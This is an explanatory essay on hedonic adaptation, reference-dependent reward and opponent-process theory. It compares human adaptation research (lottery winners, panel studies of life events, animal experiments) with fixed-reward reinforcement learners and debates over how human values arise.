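# Hedonic adaptation and reference-dependent reward in humans and in fixed-reward learners

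## The question and its basic terms

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a feeling while the circumstance that caused it lasts. It is one of several effects in which people judge what they get against a reference point, the level that separates better from worse. For example, two people might each earn $60,000 this year, when last year one earned $40,000 and the other $80,000. Most observers would expect the first to be pleased and the second to feel poorer, and they might also expect this difference to shrink if both salaries stayed the same for long enough. A standard reinforcement learner, an artificial system that learns by trial and error from a numerical score, would normally get the same score for $60,000 whatever it had earned the year before.

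Experiments on pay support the view that people judge rewards relative to a reference point. *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) cites studies in which people preferred rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments added up to less, and others in which people reported more satisfaction when outcomes improved over time. Last year's salary is only one possible reference point. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) distinguishes expectations that adjust to current circumstances (the "hedonic treadmill") from comparison with a level that a person wishes to reach. Whether these findings matter for building machines that share human values depends a good deal on where in a mind the comparison takes place.

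### Feeling, learning and choice

A reference point can affect what a person feels, what they learn from, and what they choose. It can affect one of these without affecting the others. People don't distinguish the three in everyday talk, because someone who feels a pay cut as a loss will usually also remember it as a loss and work to avoid another.

Economists have used the word "utility" for both feeling and choice, and *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes the two meanings. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an outcome feels, which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word in 1789. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a decision, which economists infer from what people choose. The paper opens with the example of a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning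 he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal decision utility for him even though their experienced utilities differ.

The reference point for a person's feelings can shift without changing their choices. In a standard demonstration that Kahneman and colleagues describe, a person puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, and after a while both hands feel neither hot nor cold. The temperature that feels neutral has shifted by a different amount for each hand, but the person could still use a thermometer to pick out the warmer pail. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, argue that people underestimate how far they will adapt to changed circumstances, and so make systematic errors when they forecast their own feelings. For example, a worker who doesn't account for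 adaptation might give up evenings and weekends for a raise whose pleasure soon fades.

A choice can also depend on a reference point when the later experience does not. Kahneman and colleagues note that decision makers sometimes appear to judge a transaction by the pleasure or pain of getting or giving up a good, and to neglect what it is like to own it. Someone might refuse to swap one mug for another because they already own the first, although either would serve equally well at breakfast for years.

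Learning is a separate matter, because people learn from their memory of a feeling, which Kahneman and colleagues call *remembered utility*, and that memory can be inaccurate. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water gradually warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, but when asked which they would repeat, 69 percent chose the longer. In a replication with 37 new participants, 65 percent did.

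The preference was strongest among people who had felt the pain ease. Of the 21 who recorded a clear decline (on average from 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale), 17 chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Participants apparently remembered each trial as an average of its worst and last moments, giving almost no weight to duration. That average explains the result without a moving reference point, so the result does not establish one. It does show that the memory people learn from can differ from what they felt, and that their choices then follow the memory. The evidence comes from short episodes that participants sat through passively, none of which mixed pleasure with pain, so it only weakly supports claims about careers or marriages.

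### Reinforcement learning in brief

The same distinctions apply to artificial learners, although feeling drops out of the description. In reinforcement learning, as Dubey and colleagues set it out, a learner finds itself at each step in some *state*, such as a position in a maze, and takes an *action*, such as a move to the left. The environment responds with a new state and a *reward*, a single number that may be positive, zero or negative. The learner's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. Training aims to increase the *return*, which is the sum of future rewards after a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, has shrunk each one once for every step of delay:

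G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A learner cannot observe the return in advance. It keeps a *value estimate* V for each state, a prediction of the return from there onwards, and corrects the estimate after each step by means of the *prediction error* δ:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

A positive error δ means the step turned out better than the estimate implied, so the learner raises the estimate by a fraction of δ called the learning rate. Many algorithms keep estimates for actions as well as states, so they can select the action with the highest estimated value.

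Consider a job that lasts three years and pays $40,000, then $60,000, then $80,000. Let the reward be the pay in tens of thousands of dollars, so 4, 6 and 8, and let γ be 0.9. The return from the start is 4 + 0.9 × 6 + 0.81 × 8 = 15.88. Suppose that a learner begins with every estimate at zero, works through the job several times, and moves each estimate by the full prediction error. (A learning rate of 1 is safe here because nothing in the example is random.) The errors are then:

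| Run through the job | Error in year 1 | Error in year 2 | Error in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first run, the errors equal the rewards because the estimates are all zero. On the second run, the error for the third year is zero, and the estimate for the second year rises by 0.9 × 8, the discounted pay of the third year. The final salary doesn't affect the estimate for the first year until the third run. By the end of that run, the errors in the first column add up to 15.88, the true return. From the fourth run on, every error is zero, although the rewards are still 4, 6 and 8.

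Suppose two learners enter the final year with estimates of 8 and 4, and each receives a reward of 6. Their prediction errors are −2 and +2. Like the two earners described at the start, they receive the same amount but are surprised in opposite directions. After a single update, both estimates are 6. A system can therefore learn from a relative signal and still arrive at absolute values and make absolute choices based on them. Many training methods also use baseline subtraction, which removes an expected or average reward from the signal to reduce noise.

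A *fixed-reward learner* is one whose reward depends only on the external outcome, by an unchanging rule. This is close to the ordinary case in reinforcement learning, where Gershman calls it a basic premise of most approaches that reward depends only on the state of the environment. Unlike people, who like a rising wage, such a learner can prefer a falling one. If the three-year job paid 8, then 6, then 4, its return would be 8 + 5.4 + 3.24 = 16.64, so a fixed-reward learner choosing between the two contracts would take the falling one. With γ at exactly 1, it would be indifferent.

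The definition needs the word "external" because theorists can redescribe almost any relative reward as an absolute one. Food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. Gershman points out that a theorist can describe this without a reward rule that shifts with the animal's condition, by counting hunger as part of the state. "Food when hungry" and "food when full" are then different states, each with a constant reward. Similarly, if the state includes last year's pay, an unchanging rule can assign a higher reward to $60,000 after a raise than after a cut.

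Kahneman and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in their theory of how to add up experienced utility over time. The relative appeal of a strenuous walk and a good book in the afternoon depends on whether a person spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer, so no one can score the afternoon's activities in isolation and sum the results. They instead added up momentary feelings, assuming that each feeling already reflects whatever came before.

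So the mathematics of reinforcement learning allows a reference point. A fixed-reward learner's reward depends only on the outcome, while a person's also depends on their history and expectations. A designer can use both kinds of reward. Dubey and colleagues separate the *objective* reward, which defines what the designer wants the system to achieve, from the *subjective* reward, which the system learns from. The subjective reward can include a moving reference point while the objective reward stays fixed.

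### Would humanlike drives yield humanlike values?

Interest in this contrast comes partly from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. Alignment researchers disagree about how human values arise, and so about how closely a machine's rewards would have to resemble human ones.

Some hold that values grow out of a fairly simple set of innate drives and a great deal of learning. Proponents of shard theory, an account of this kind from the alignment field, argue that genes could not encode in advance where in the brain a learned concept such as death will form, so evolution could hardly have wired in an attitude towards it. Evolution could, however, supply a general learning process and some comparatively crude signals to guide it. If that is right, a machine with similar signals and a similar upbringing might end up with similar values.

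*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), which credits shard theory and the writer Steven Byrnes, gives language a larger role. It argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the cortex learns without reward, and that low-level reward signals help tie these concepts to behaviour. This would loosen the link between drives and values. A system could learn the concept of fairness from human speech and writing even if its reward were very unlike a human's, though it might not act on the concept. The essay's preface warns that it speculates far ahead of the science and is almost certainly wrong in many respects.

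Yudkowsky (2009) takes the opposing position in *Value is Fragile*, claiming that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. His leading example of a small but ruinous omission is boredom. He imagines a mind with nearly all of human value except the desire not to do the same thing over and over, and concludes that it would replay one highly optimized experience until the end of time. He rejects the objection that any successful mind would have boredom because it evolved for its usefulness. Human boredom, he argues, is "just a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out into us". Usefulness justifies only so much exploration, and most possible maximizers would search efficiently and then repeat the best option they had found.

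Gershman gives an example that fits this prediction. If the exit of a maze carries a reward and the game does not end there, an agent that maximizes value will stay at the exit indefinitely, whereas a person would lose interest. The word "simple" in the first position is also doubtful. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the innate part of human motivation as "an intricate scaffold of intermediate rewards", which includes signals for play, exploration, social bonding and mimicry, along with many that researchers have not yet named. An engineer who wanted to copy human drives would have to copy parts that nobody has identified. These parts would not appear by accident in the pursuit of capability either, since people with very different social instincts can be equally intelligent.

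Hedonic adaptation resembles boredom in that both push people to move on from good things they already have. The claim that adaptation is useful has some support. In simulations by Dubey and colleagues, agents whose reward included expectations and comparisons learned faster than standard agents in a wide range of environments. This is evidence against the moving reference being a mere accident of human evolution, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's answer, because a mechanism that speeds up learning has no obvious use once there is little left to learn. It is also unclear whether people would want a machine to preserve their tendency to adapt. Many would be glad to go on enjoying a raise for ten years, but probably far fewer would agree to live the same pleasant afternoon forever, even with a guarantee that they would never tire of it.

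## Hedonic adaptation: how far feelings return to a baseline

The theory of hedonic adaptation grew out of research on perception. In 1948 the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus against an *adaptation level*, the level at which it feels neutral. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) illustrates the idea with lifted weights. An object feels heavy if it weighs more than the lifter's adaptation level and light if it weighs less. Helson calculated the level as a weighted geometric mean of everything the person had lifted before. If someone has lifted one object of 100 grams and one of 400, and both count equally, the level is 200 grams (the square root of 100 × 400). Each new object shifts the mean, so after a few weeks of moving furniture, a parcel that once felt heavy will feel light.

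In 1971 Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell applied this to happiness. They proposed that people feel pleasure when their circumstances are better than their adaptation level, and that the new circumstances then enter the average and raise it. The pleasure therefore fades unless their circumstances keep improving, an effect Brickman and Campbell called the *hedonic treadmill*. They thought that people also compare their circumstances with other parts of their own lives and, above all, with the lives of people around them. They accepted some odd consequences, including that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost everything afterwards would seem good by comparison.

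### A simple model

The basic mechanism takes two lines of algebra. Let x be a person's circumstances at some step in time and b their reference point:

felt value = x − b

new b = b + η(x − b)

The rate η, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that the reference point closes at each step. The second line has the same form as the correction that a reinforcement learner makes to a value estimate. Suppose that a person has long been used to x = 0, so that b is also 0, and that x then rises to 10 for good. With η = 0.1, the model gives:

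| Steps after the rise | x | b | Felt value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 10 | 5.22 | 4.78 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.78 | 1.22 |

After t steps the felt value is 10 × 0.9ᵗ, which halves about every six and a half steps. It sums to 100 over all time, so a permanent improvement yields no more total pleasure than ten steps at a felt value of 10. To go on feeling 10, the person would need x to rise by another 1 at every step, because b would rise by 1 each step too. If x instead fell back to 0 after 20 steps, the felt value would drop to −8.78, an after-effect of opposite sign.

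In this model everyone adapts completely in the end. Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein published a more flexible version in 1999, which Luhmann and Intelisano describe. In their version, felt value is c + f(x − b), where f is an S-shaped curve that is steepest near the reference point, and c is a constant for events that feel good or bad regardless of what came before. Starting a romantic relationship might have a positive c, so its pleasure would level off above zero. The constant allows for partial adaptation but weakens the theory, because anyone who picks c for each event after seeing the data can fit any final level.

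Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish a shift in the reference point from *desensitization*, in which the curve f becomes flatter. After a raise, a person whose reference point has shifted should still enjoy a bonus on top of the new salary, while a desensitized person would enjoy the bonus less too. Frederick and Loewenstein's rate of adaptation (η here) can be anything from 0 to 1. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a rate of 0 as comparison with the average of all past stimuli, but in the formula a rate of 0 means the reference point never moves. The reference point would track a plain average only if the rate shrank as experiences accumulated.

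Psychologists also use "baseline" for the level of happiness a person returns to, or *set point*, whereas the reference point b is a level of circumstances. If felt value is s + (x − b), where s is the set point, then after a raise b rises to match x and the feeling returns to s. Brickman and Campbell in effect assumed that s was zero for everyone. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen, who introduced the term "set point" in 1996, assumed that it varied from person to person and was largely inherited. They estimated from twin data that genes account for 80 percent of the differences in the stable component of well-being, and suggested that trying to be happier may be "as futile as trying to be taller".

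Their estimate doesn't support so strong a comparison, because it excludes fluctuations in well-being. Across studies, genes account for an average of 30 to 40 percent of the differences between people in well-being as a whole. Well-being is also less stable than the word "set" suggests. When researchers measure the same people twice, the correlation between the two scores falls as the interval grows, and levels off at about 0.3 for well-being and 0.6 for personality.

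### Lottery winners and accident victims

The most famous evidence for the treadmill comes from a small study, *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 major lottery winners with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the controls, and they took significantly less pleasure from a series of mundane events. This may be because ordinary pleasures seem small in contrast with the peak experience of winning, and because people get used to the new pleasures that money buys.

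The accident victims were significantly less happy than the controls, although popular accounts often say they had returned to normal. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill*, recalculated the gap from the original data as about 0.75 standard deviations, which most psychologists would consider large. The confusion arose because the victims' average was still above the midpoint of the scale. But most people rate themselves above the midpoint, so a person can be much less happy than is typical and still score above it. In a World Values Survey that Diener and colleagues cite, 80 percent of respondents said they were very or quite happy.

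The result for the winners is weak for a different reason. With 22 people in each group, a difference must reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real but moderate benefit. It was also cross-sectional, comparing different people at one time, so it had no measure of the winners' happiness before they won. They might have been less happy than the controls and gained from the money, or been happier and lost some of that happiness.

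Many other early studies found that income, health and other circumstances correlated only weakly with happiness, and psychologists took this as a sign that people adapt. This evidence had a similar gap, because a weak correlation across people doesn't show that anyone's happiness rose and then fell back. A weak correlation can also hide large differences at the extremes. Luhmann and Intelisano note that income explains only about 9 percent of the variation in well-being, even though well-being can differ substantially between poor and rich people.

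### Following people through life events

Panel studies, which survey the same people year after year, are a much better test. The German Socio-Economic Panel has asked a representative sample about their life satisfaction every year since 1984. Some of its members marry, lose a spouse or lose a job during the study, so researchers can compare their ratings from before the event with those from many years afterwards. Much of this work is by Richard Lucas, a co-author of the 2006 review.

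Germans who married reported a short-term increase in satisfaction and then, on average, returned fairly quickly to their earlier level. Those who lost a spouse recovered almost fully, but this took about eight years. People who lost their jobs reported a long-lasting drop. Lucas followed people in two nationally representative panels for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell by a moderate to large amount and recovered very little. Those officially certified as fully disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations below their own earlier level.

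Later reviews and a meta-analysis, which Luhmann and Intelisano summarize, mostly agree with this ordering, except on divorce. Lucas's 2005 analysis found a lasting change after divorce, whereas the later reviews suggest that people adapt within a few years, faster than after bereavement.

| Event | Average return to earlier life satisfaction | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Full, within a few years | Similar people who stayed single became less satisfied over the same years |
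| Birth of a child | Full, within a few years | Satisfaction and day-to-day feelings move in different directions |
| Divorce | Probably full, within a few years | An earlier German analysis found a lasting change |
| Death of a spouse | Nearly full, in about eight years | The length of recovery varies between studies |
| Unemployment | Partial | The effect can outlast the unemployment |
| Disability | Very little in seven years | The drop is larger for more severe disability |

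The first row shows how much a finding of adaptation can depend on the comparison used. Yap, Anusic and Lucas (2012), whose study Luhmann and Intelisano describe, matched people who married with similar people who didn't. The married group returned to its earlier level of satisfaction, as in previous studies, but the unmarried group became less satisfied over the same period. Marriage seems to have kept people more satisfied than they would otherwise have been. Whether they adapted "fully" depends on whether the baseline is their own past or the life they would have led unmarried. The second baseline is better for judging the effect of marriage, provided that the matching accounted for the differences between the two groups.

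Unemployment is harder to explain with the simple model. If a person's reference point falls while they are out of work, a new job at the old salary should feel better than the old job did. Diener and colleagues report the opposite, a lasting effect on well-being even after people find work again, and say that existing theories don't explain it. Perhaps unemployment does damage that a new job can't repair, for instance to a person's sense of security, in which case x has not returned to where it was.

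*Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics*, a recent paper, draws a distinction that might explain part of the pattern. People tend to recover from *independent* events, which they did nothing to cause, while *dependent* events such as job loss and divorce may lower satisfaction for longer. Low satisfaction also appears to make dependent events more likely, so some people who stay dissatisfied after losing a job may be in a cycle of dissatisfaction and further setbacks. The distinction can't explain the whole pattern, because disability is often an independent event yet shows the least recovery.

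Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler proposed another explanation, that a circumstance goes on affecting people for as long as it draws their attention. People soon stop noticing a new kitchen, but chronic pain keeps drawing their attention. According to the related *hedonic adaptation prevention model*, people adapt more slowly to good changes that bring varied experiences and that they continue to appreciate. For example, someone who spends a raise at the same restaurant every Friday should adapt to the raise sooner than someone who spends it on different things. Luhmann and Intelisano cite one short longitudinal study in support of this model. Nobody had rigorously tested the attention theories when Diener and colleagues wrote.

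People also differ widely around all these averages. After marriage, changes in satisfaction varied almost as much between people as their baseline satisfaction had. Some people were still above their baseline many years later, and others had declined for good. People who were less satisfied to begin with gained more, possibly because the happiest already had plenty of support from others. In the recent study *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population*, 4,999 people completed the same questionnaire twice, six years apart. The average score was 27.0 both times, but the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.66. Measurement error explains part of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, but some people's satisfaction must also have risen while others' fell.

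Diener and colleagues concluded that the treadmill theory needed five revisions. Set points are usually positive, not neutral, and they differ between people. One person can have several, since pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. People also differ in how far they adapt to the same event. The revision that departs furthest from the original theory is that set points can change. It rests partly on 17 years of German data, in which well-being changed significantly between the first five years and the last five for 24 percent of people, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9 percent. Diener and colleagues still regard adaptation as common and often quick, but they doubt that an automatic process like the eye's adjustment to darkness can explain it.

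The revised theory fits the evidence better but rules out much less. If set points can change and people adapt to different extents, almost any course of satisfaction after an event is consistent with it. The original treadmill theory made a precise prediction that turned out to be false for several important events, and no equally precise theory has replaced it.

### Does money go on mattering?

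Findings about national wealth and happiness seem to contradict each other. The economist Richard Easterlin observed in 1974 that national happiness stays roughly constant as incomes rise, as the treadmill theory predicts. But if people adapted completely, only recent changes in wealth would affect their happiness, not long-standing wealth. Diener and colleagues cite a review that found that a nation's level of wealth strongly predicts its well-being, while changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. Rich countries also tend to protect human rights better, so part of the difference in well-being between nations may not be due to money.

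Lotteries remove this ambiguity because chance decides who receives the money. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed Swedish players in 2016, between 5 and 22 years after a draw. For one lottery, they compared each winner of a large prize with four non-winners of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets. For the others, they compared people who had won prizes of different sizes under the same rules. The invitation letter didn't mention lotteries, so that players would not tailor their answers. The survey received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69 percent, from players who had won a total of $277 million after tax. The researchers published their analysis plan before seeing any answers.

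For every $100,000 won, life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Satisfaction with personal finances was 0.067 standard deviations higher. The estimates for happiness (0.016) and mental health (0.013) were smaller and not statistically significant. At the rate for life satisfaction, a prize would need to be about $1.6 million to produce the difference of 0.6 standard deviations that the 1978 study needed to detect an effect. A null result in a sample of that size is therefore not much evidence against the Swedish finding.

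Lindqvist and colleagues found no sign that the benefit faded with time since the win. In the simple model, with yearly steps and η = 0.1, the felt value of a prize would be six times as large after 5 years as after 22. Their test, which split the winners at 2005, might have missed a gentler decline. The survey also began five years after the latest wins, too late to detect any adaptation in the first months or years. Most winners didn't squander the money, however. Earlier research on Swedish players found that the extra wealth was still detectable well over a decade later, so the change in circumstances lasted, as a test of adaptation requires.

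The results for happiness and mental health are harder to interpret, because winners may have felt better at first and then adapted, or the money may never have improved their daily mood much. Only ratings from soon after the draw could distinguish these explanations. The pattern fits a suggestion by Diener and colleagues that people's judgements of their lives might adapt more slowly than their moods. A winner judging her life as a whole will probably remember that her mortgage is paid off, but she may not think about it during an ordinary day at work.

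### Feelings or ratings

Nearly all of this evidence consists of people's ratings on a numerical scale, and a rating can return to its old level even if the feeling does not. Suppose someone who used 10 to mean the best life imaginable loses the use of his legs, and starts using 10 to mean the best life imaginable in a wheelchair. His rating could climb from 5 back to 7 even if his days feel no better. Researchers call this *scale recalibration*.

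If people adjust the scale to their new circumstances, their ratings will drift back towards normal, and they will seem to adapt more than they do. This is therefore a stronger objection to the findings on marriage and widowhood, where ratings recovered, than to those on disability, where they stayed low. Adjusting the scale may have hidden part of the harm of disability, but it is unlikely to have caused a drop that lasted seven years.

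Researchers can look for recalibration by asking several questions about the same thing and checking whether the answers relate to each other in the same way on each occasion. Statisticians call this *measurement invariance*. If people had changed what they meant by some of the answers, the pattern would normally shift. The six-year study of 4,999 people found measurement invariance over time, which suggests that ordinary respondents kept using the answers in the same way. But the test can't detect a person who adjusts every answer by the same amount, and the result may not apply after something as drastic as paralysis, which few people in a general sample have just been through.

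Researchers can also ask how often people had particular feelings, since "how often" leaves less room for interpretation than "how satisfied". The Swedish measure of mental health did this by asking about the previous two weeks. Winners' overall satisfaction rose more than these reports of frequency did, the opposite of what one would expect if winners had merely become harder to please.

Records of behaviour avoid rating scales. In earlier work on the same lotteries, the Swedish team found that winners used slightly fewer prescribed mental health drugs, by 0.023 standard deviations on a comparable measure. This effect is close to the survey estimate for mental health and, because the sample was larger, statistically clear. It suggests that the small benefit in the survey was real rather than an artefact of how people filled in the form. However, prescriptions only reflect feelings bad enough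 to take to a doctor, so they can't show whether someone enjoys a new house less than she used to.

The steps on a scale may also be unequal, so that moving from 2 to 3 involves a larger change in feeling than moving from 7 to 8. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that for uneven steps to cancel their result for life satisfaction, the gap between the bottom 0.1 percent and the bottom 1 percent of people would have to be over 100 times as large as the gap between the 10th percentile and the 99.9th. That makes uneven steps an unlikely explanation, but the calculation doesn't address whether winners and non-winners use the scale differently.

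### Mispredicting adaptation

Researchers use two biases to describe people's failure to foresee their own adaptation. *Impact bias* is the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long a future event will affect one's feelings. *Projection bias* is the tendency to assume one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food for the week. Projection bias can cause impact bias, because a person who doesn't expect their reference point to move will expect their pleasure to last.

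The simple model can show the size of the error. Take the permanent rise of 10 with η = 0.1, and suppose a person's forecast lies halfway between what they will feel and what they would feel if their reference point stayed at 0. They predict a feeling of 6.7 for the tenth step after the rise but feel 3.5. Over the first 20 steps, they expect a total of about 144 but get 88. Someone who ignored adaptation entirely would expect 200. Some economists argue that errors like this lead people to spend too much time earning money and too little on their families and health, to which they adapt less.

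Such errors are easy to confuse with adaptation. The researchers in the 1978 study wrote that the paralysed people were happier than "might have been expected", and readers took this as a sign that they had adapted. Diener and colleagues point out that a gap between how people feel and how others think they should feel reflects the others' forecasts more than adaptation. A healthy person who imagines paralysis may think only of the accident and the wheelchair, and forget that the person would still have meals, friends and television. Their forecast would then be too gloomy from the first day, even if nobody ever adapted.

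The panel results also mean that pessimistic forecasts aren't always wrong. Someone who expects a severe disability to lower their satisfaction for many years is right on average, although they may still exaggerate the depth of the drop. With lottery prizes, too, people may be more likely to misjudge the size of the effect. The Swedish evidence supports a player who expects an extra $100,000 to leave her more satisfied with her life ten years from now, but the average gain is less than a tenth of a point out of ten, which is probably smaller than she expects.

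## Opponent processes: why a feeling leaves its opposite behind

The simple moving-reference model predicts that someone who loses an advantage they have grown used to will feel worse than before they had it. Solomon and Corbit's *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation* (1974) explains such after-effects differently. It begins with an invented example of a woman who finds a lump in her breast at work. She is terrified, and after a few hours the terror eases into anxiety. Her doctor tells her that the lump is only a blocked gland, and minutes later she is smiling at strangers, much happier than on an ordinary day. A few hours after that, she feels normal again. Solomon and Corbit argue that the brain opposes strong feelings, whether pleasant or unpleasant, and that this opposition outlasts whatever caused the feeling.

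### The two processes

In their theory, a stimulus first sets off a *primary process*, a, which follows it closely. It rises quickly, continues for as long as the stimulus does, and then stops. The primary process sets off an *opponent process*, b, which has the opposite emotional sign and is slow to start, slow to build up and slow to fade. The person feels the difference between the two:

felt state = a − b

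The feeling peaks early, because process b has barely begun. It then declines to a plateau as b builds up. When the stimulus ends, process a drops to zero almost at once but b fades more slowly, so the person feels the opposite until b is gone.

Solomon and Corbit also assume that the opponent process grows stronger with use and weaker with disuse, while the primary process stays much the same. A stronger opponent process starts sooner, rises higher and takes longer to fade. Repeating a stimulus should therefore weaken the original feeling and strengthen the after-effect. They compare this to an immune system that produces antibodies more efficiently after repeated infections.

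Suppose a pleasant stimulus gives a = 10 for ten steps and then stops. At each step, b moves 10 percent of the way towards k × a, where k is the strength of the opponent process. Let k be 0.5 for a new stimulus and 0.9 for a familiar one.

| Moment | Felt state, k = 0.5 | Felt state, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus begins | 10 | 10 |
| After 5 steps | 8.0 | 6.3 |
| After 10 steps, just before the stimulus ends | 6.7 | 4.1 |
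| Just after it ends | −3.3 | −5.9 |
| 10 steps later | −1.1 | −2.0 |

If the stimulus continued indefinitely, the felt state would level off at 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. The initial peak is 10 in both because this version leaves out the earlier start of a strong opponent process, which would lower the second peak.

Summed over time, the felt state totals about 83 during the new stimulus and −33 afterwards, compared with 69 and −59 for the familiar one. If the stronger opponent process also faded at half the speed, 5 percent per step, the after-effect would total −117 and outweigh the pleasure. With the signs reversed, the same arithmetic describes an unpleasant experience that someone might repeat for the relief that follows.

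With k fixed at 1, these equations are the same as those of the simple moving-reference model. Opponent-process theory differs in allowing k to be less than 1, so that a feeling can settle above neutral, and in making k grow with repetition. In the simple model, a person who has fully recovered from the ninth exposure to a stimulus will feel the tenth exactly as they felt the first. In that model, b is a standard of comparison, whereas in Solomon and Corbit's theory it is a feeling in its own right, which the primary process partly hides until the stimulus ends.

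### The original evidence

The most precise of the original evidence comes from a 1966 experiment, described by Solomon and Corbit, in which Church and colleagues gave dogs 10-second shocks to the hind feet and recorded their heart rates. The first few shocks raised the heart rate sharply, in some dogs by 150 beats a minute, and it began to fall while the shock was still on. Within five seconds of the end of the shock, it had dropped below its resting level, often by 20 to 30 beats a minute, and it took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions, the shock barely raised the heart rate, but the dip afterwards was deeper, sometimes more than 50 beats a minute, and recovery took two to five minutes.

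This supports the idea that the opponent process strengthens. If the dip were only a contrast with the earlier alarm, it should have become shallower as the alarm faded. Leftover effects from earlier sessions are also an unlikely explanation, because the dogs' heart rates recovered within minutes and the sessions were on different days.

What the dogs felt is less clear. In *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, Solomon (1980) acknowledges that he is assuming heart rate reflects emotion, and a slow heartbeat could mean calm as easily as pleasure. The dogs' behaviour did change in the expected direction. At first they screeched during the shocks and moved about warily when released. After many days they only whined, and on release they rushed around, wagged their tails and jumped up on people. But they might have been pleased because they had learned that release meant no more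 shocks that day.

The parachutist example comes from a 1967 report by Seymour Epstein. On their first jump, military parachutists were often terrified, judging by photographs of their faces and bodily signs of arousal, and they looked stunned for several minutes after landing. Experienced jumpers were tense or eager beforehand, and after landing they felt an exhilaration that often lasted two or three hours. This pattern fits the theory, but it could have other explanations. If people who hated jumping tended to give it up, the experienced group would be happier even if nobody's reaction had changed. Experienced jumpers may also enjoy having done something difficult well.

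Research on ducklings came closer to a controlled test. Soon after hatching, a duckling *imprints* on, or becomes attached to, a moving object it sees, and it gives distress calls when the object disappears. In an experiment that Solomon describes, Starr (1978) showed four groups of ducklings such an object for a total of six minutes each. One group saw it for six minutes without a break, and the others saw it twelve times for 30 seconds, with gaps of one, two or five minutes depending on the group. In the one-minute group, distress calling increased over the exposures until it filled about three quarters of the minute after each removal. It increased less in the two-minute group and not at all in the five-minute group. The ducklings that saw the object without a break called as much at their first separation as the one-minute group did at its twelfth.

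Solomon concluded that an opponent process grows only if the next exposure comes before it has decayed, which took somewhere between two and five minutes in these ducklings. However, an opponent process of fixed strength would produce much the same pattern if it hadn't worn off by the next exposure. But this doesn't easily explain why, after several days without the object, when the calling had stopped, the ducklings needed less exposure than before to return to their former level of distress. Some trace of the earlier experience must have lasted. Starr recorded only the distress, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ducklings' pleasure in the object declined as their distress at losing it grew.

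For opiates, Solomon and Corbit relied on existing descriptions of drug users. Early doses produce an intense "rush" and then euphoria, followed by craving and mild withdrawal. After several weeks of repeated use, the rush disappears and the drug makes the user feel merely normal, while withdrawal becomes agonizing and can last for months. People then take the drug mainly to escape the after-effect, and this use strengthens the opponent process further. The neuroscientists George Koob and Michel Le Moal have extended this account to brain circuits. *Addiction is a Reward Deficit and Stress Surfeit Disorder* sets out their view that the b-process in addiction combines a weakened reward system with the recruitment of the brain's stress systems, and that it begins early in drug use.

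### Later tests

Some of the best support for the theory comes from experiments that Overmier and colleagues published in 1979, again with dogs. The dogs had learned a response that let them avoid shocks, and they made it more often when they were afraid. After 18 pairings of a signal with a shock, the signal raised their rate of responding by 75 percent. Three other groups also received 282 shocks without the signal, either before, after or during the series of 18 pairings. In all three groups, the signal then had a negligible effect. Repetition had apparently made the shocks less frightening, and this did not require the dogs to associate them with the signal.

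The researchers then tested the after-effect by starting a signal at the moment a shock ended. Dogs that heard this signal after the last 40 of 300 shocks later responded about 40 percent less often when it sounded, as if it calmed them. Dogs that heard it after the first 40 shocks did not respond less often. The theory predicts this difference, because relief should be strong only after many shocks. But the dogs that heard the signal early also received 260 more shocks before the test, which could have weakened any calming effect it had.

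Tests with people have been less conclusive. Siegel and Craig (1979), in *Does negative affect beget positive affect?*, gave students a mood checklist just before and just after a final exam. Their unhappiness decreased and, as the theory predicts, their euphoria increased. But finishing an exam is good news in itself, so their euphoria could have increased without an opponent process.

*Induction of depressed mood (1984)* avoided that problem by inducing a depressed mood in the laboratory. The researchers compared people who underwent the induction with two control groups, measuring mood before, during and at several points afterwards. The results did not fully meet their criteria for an opponent process, and they concluded that the theory may not apply to depressed mood induced in this way. They acknowledged possible weaknesses in their design.

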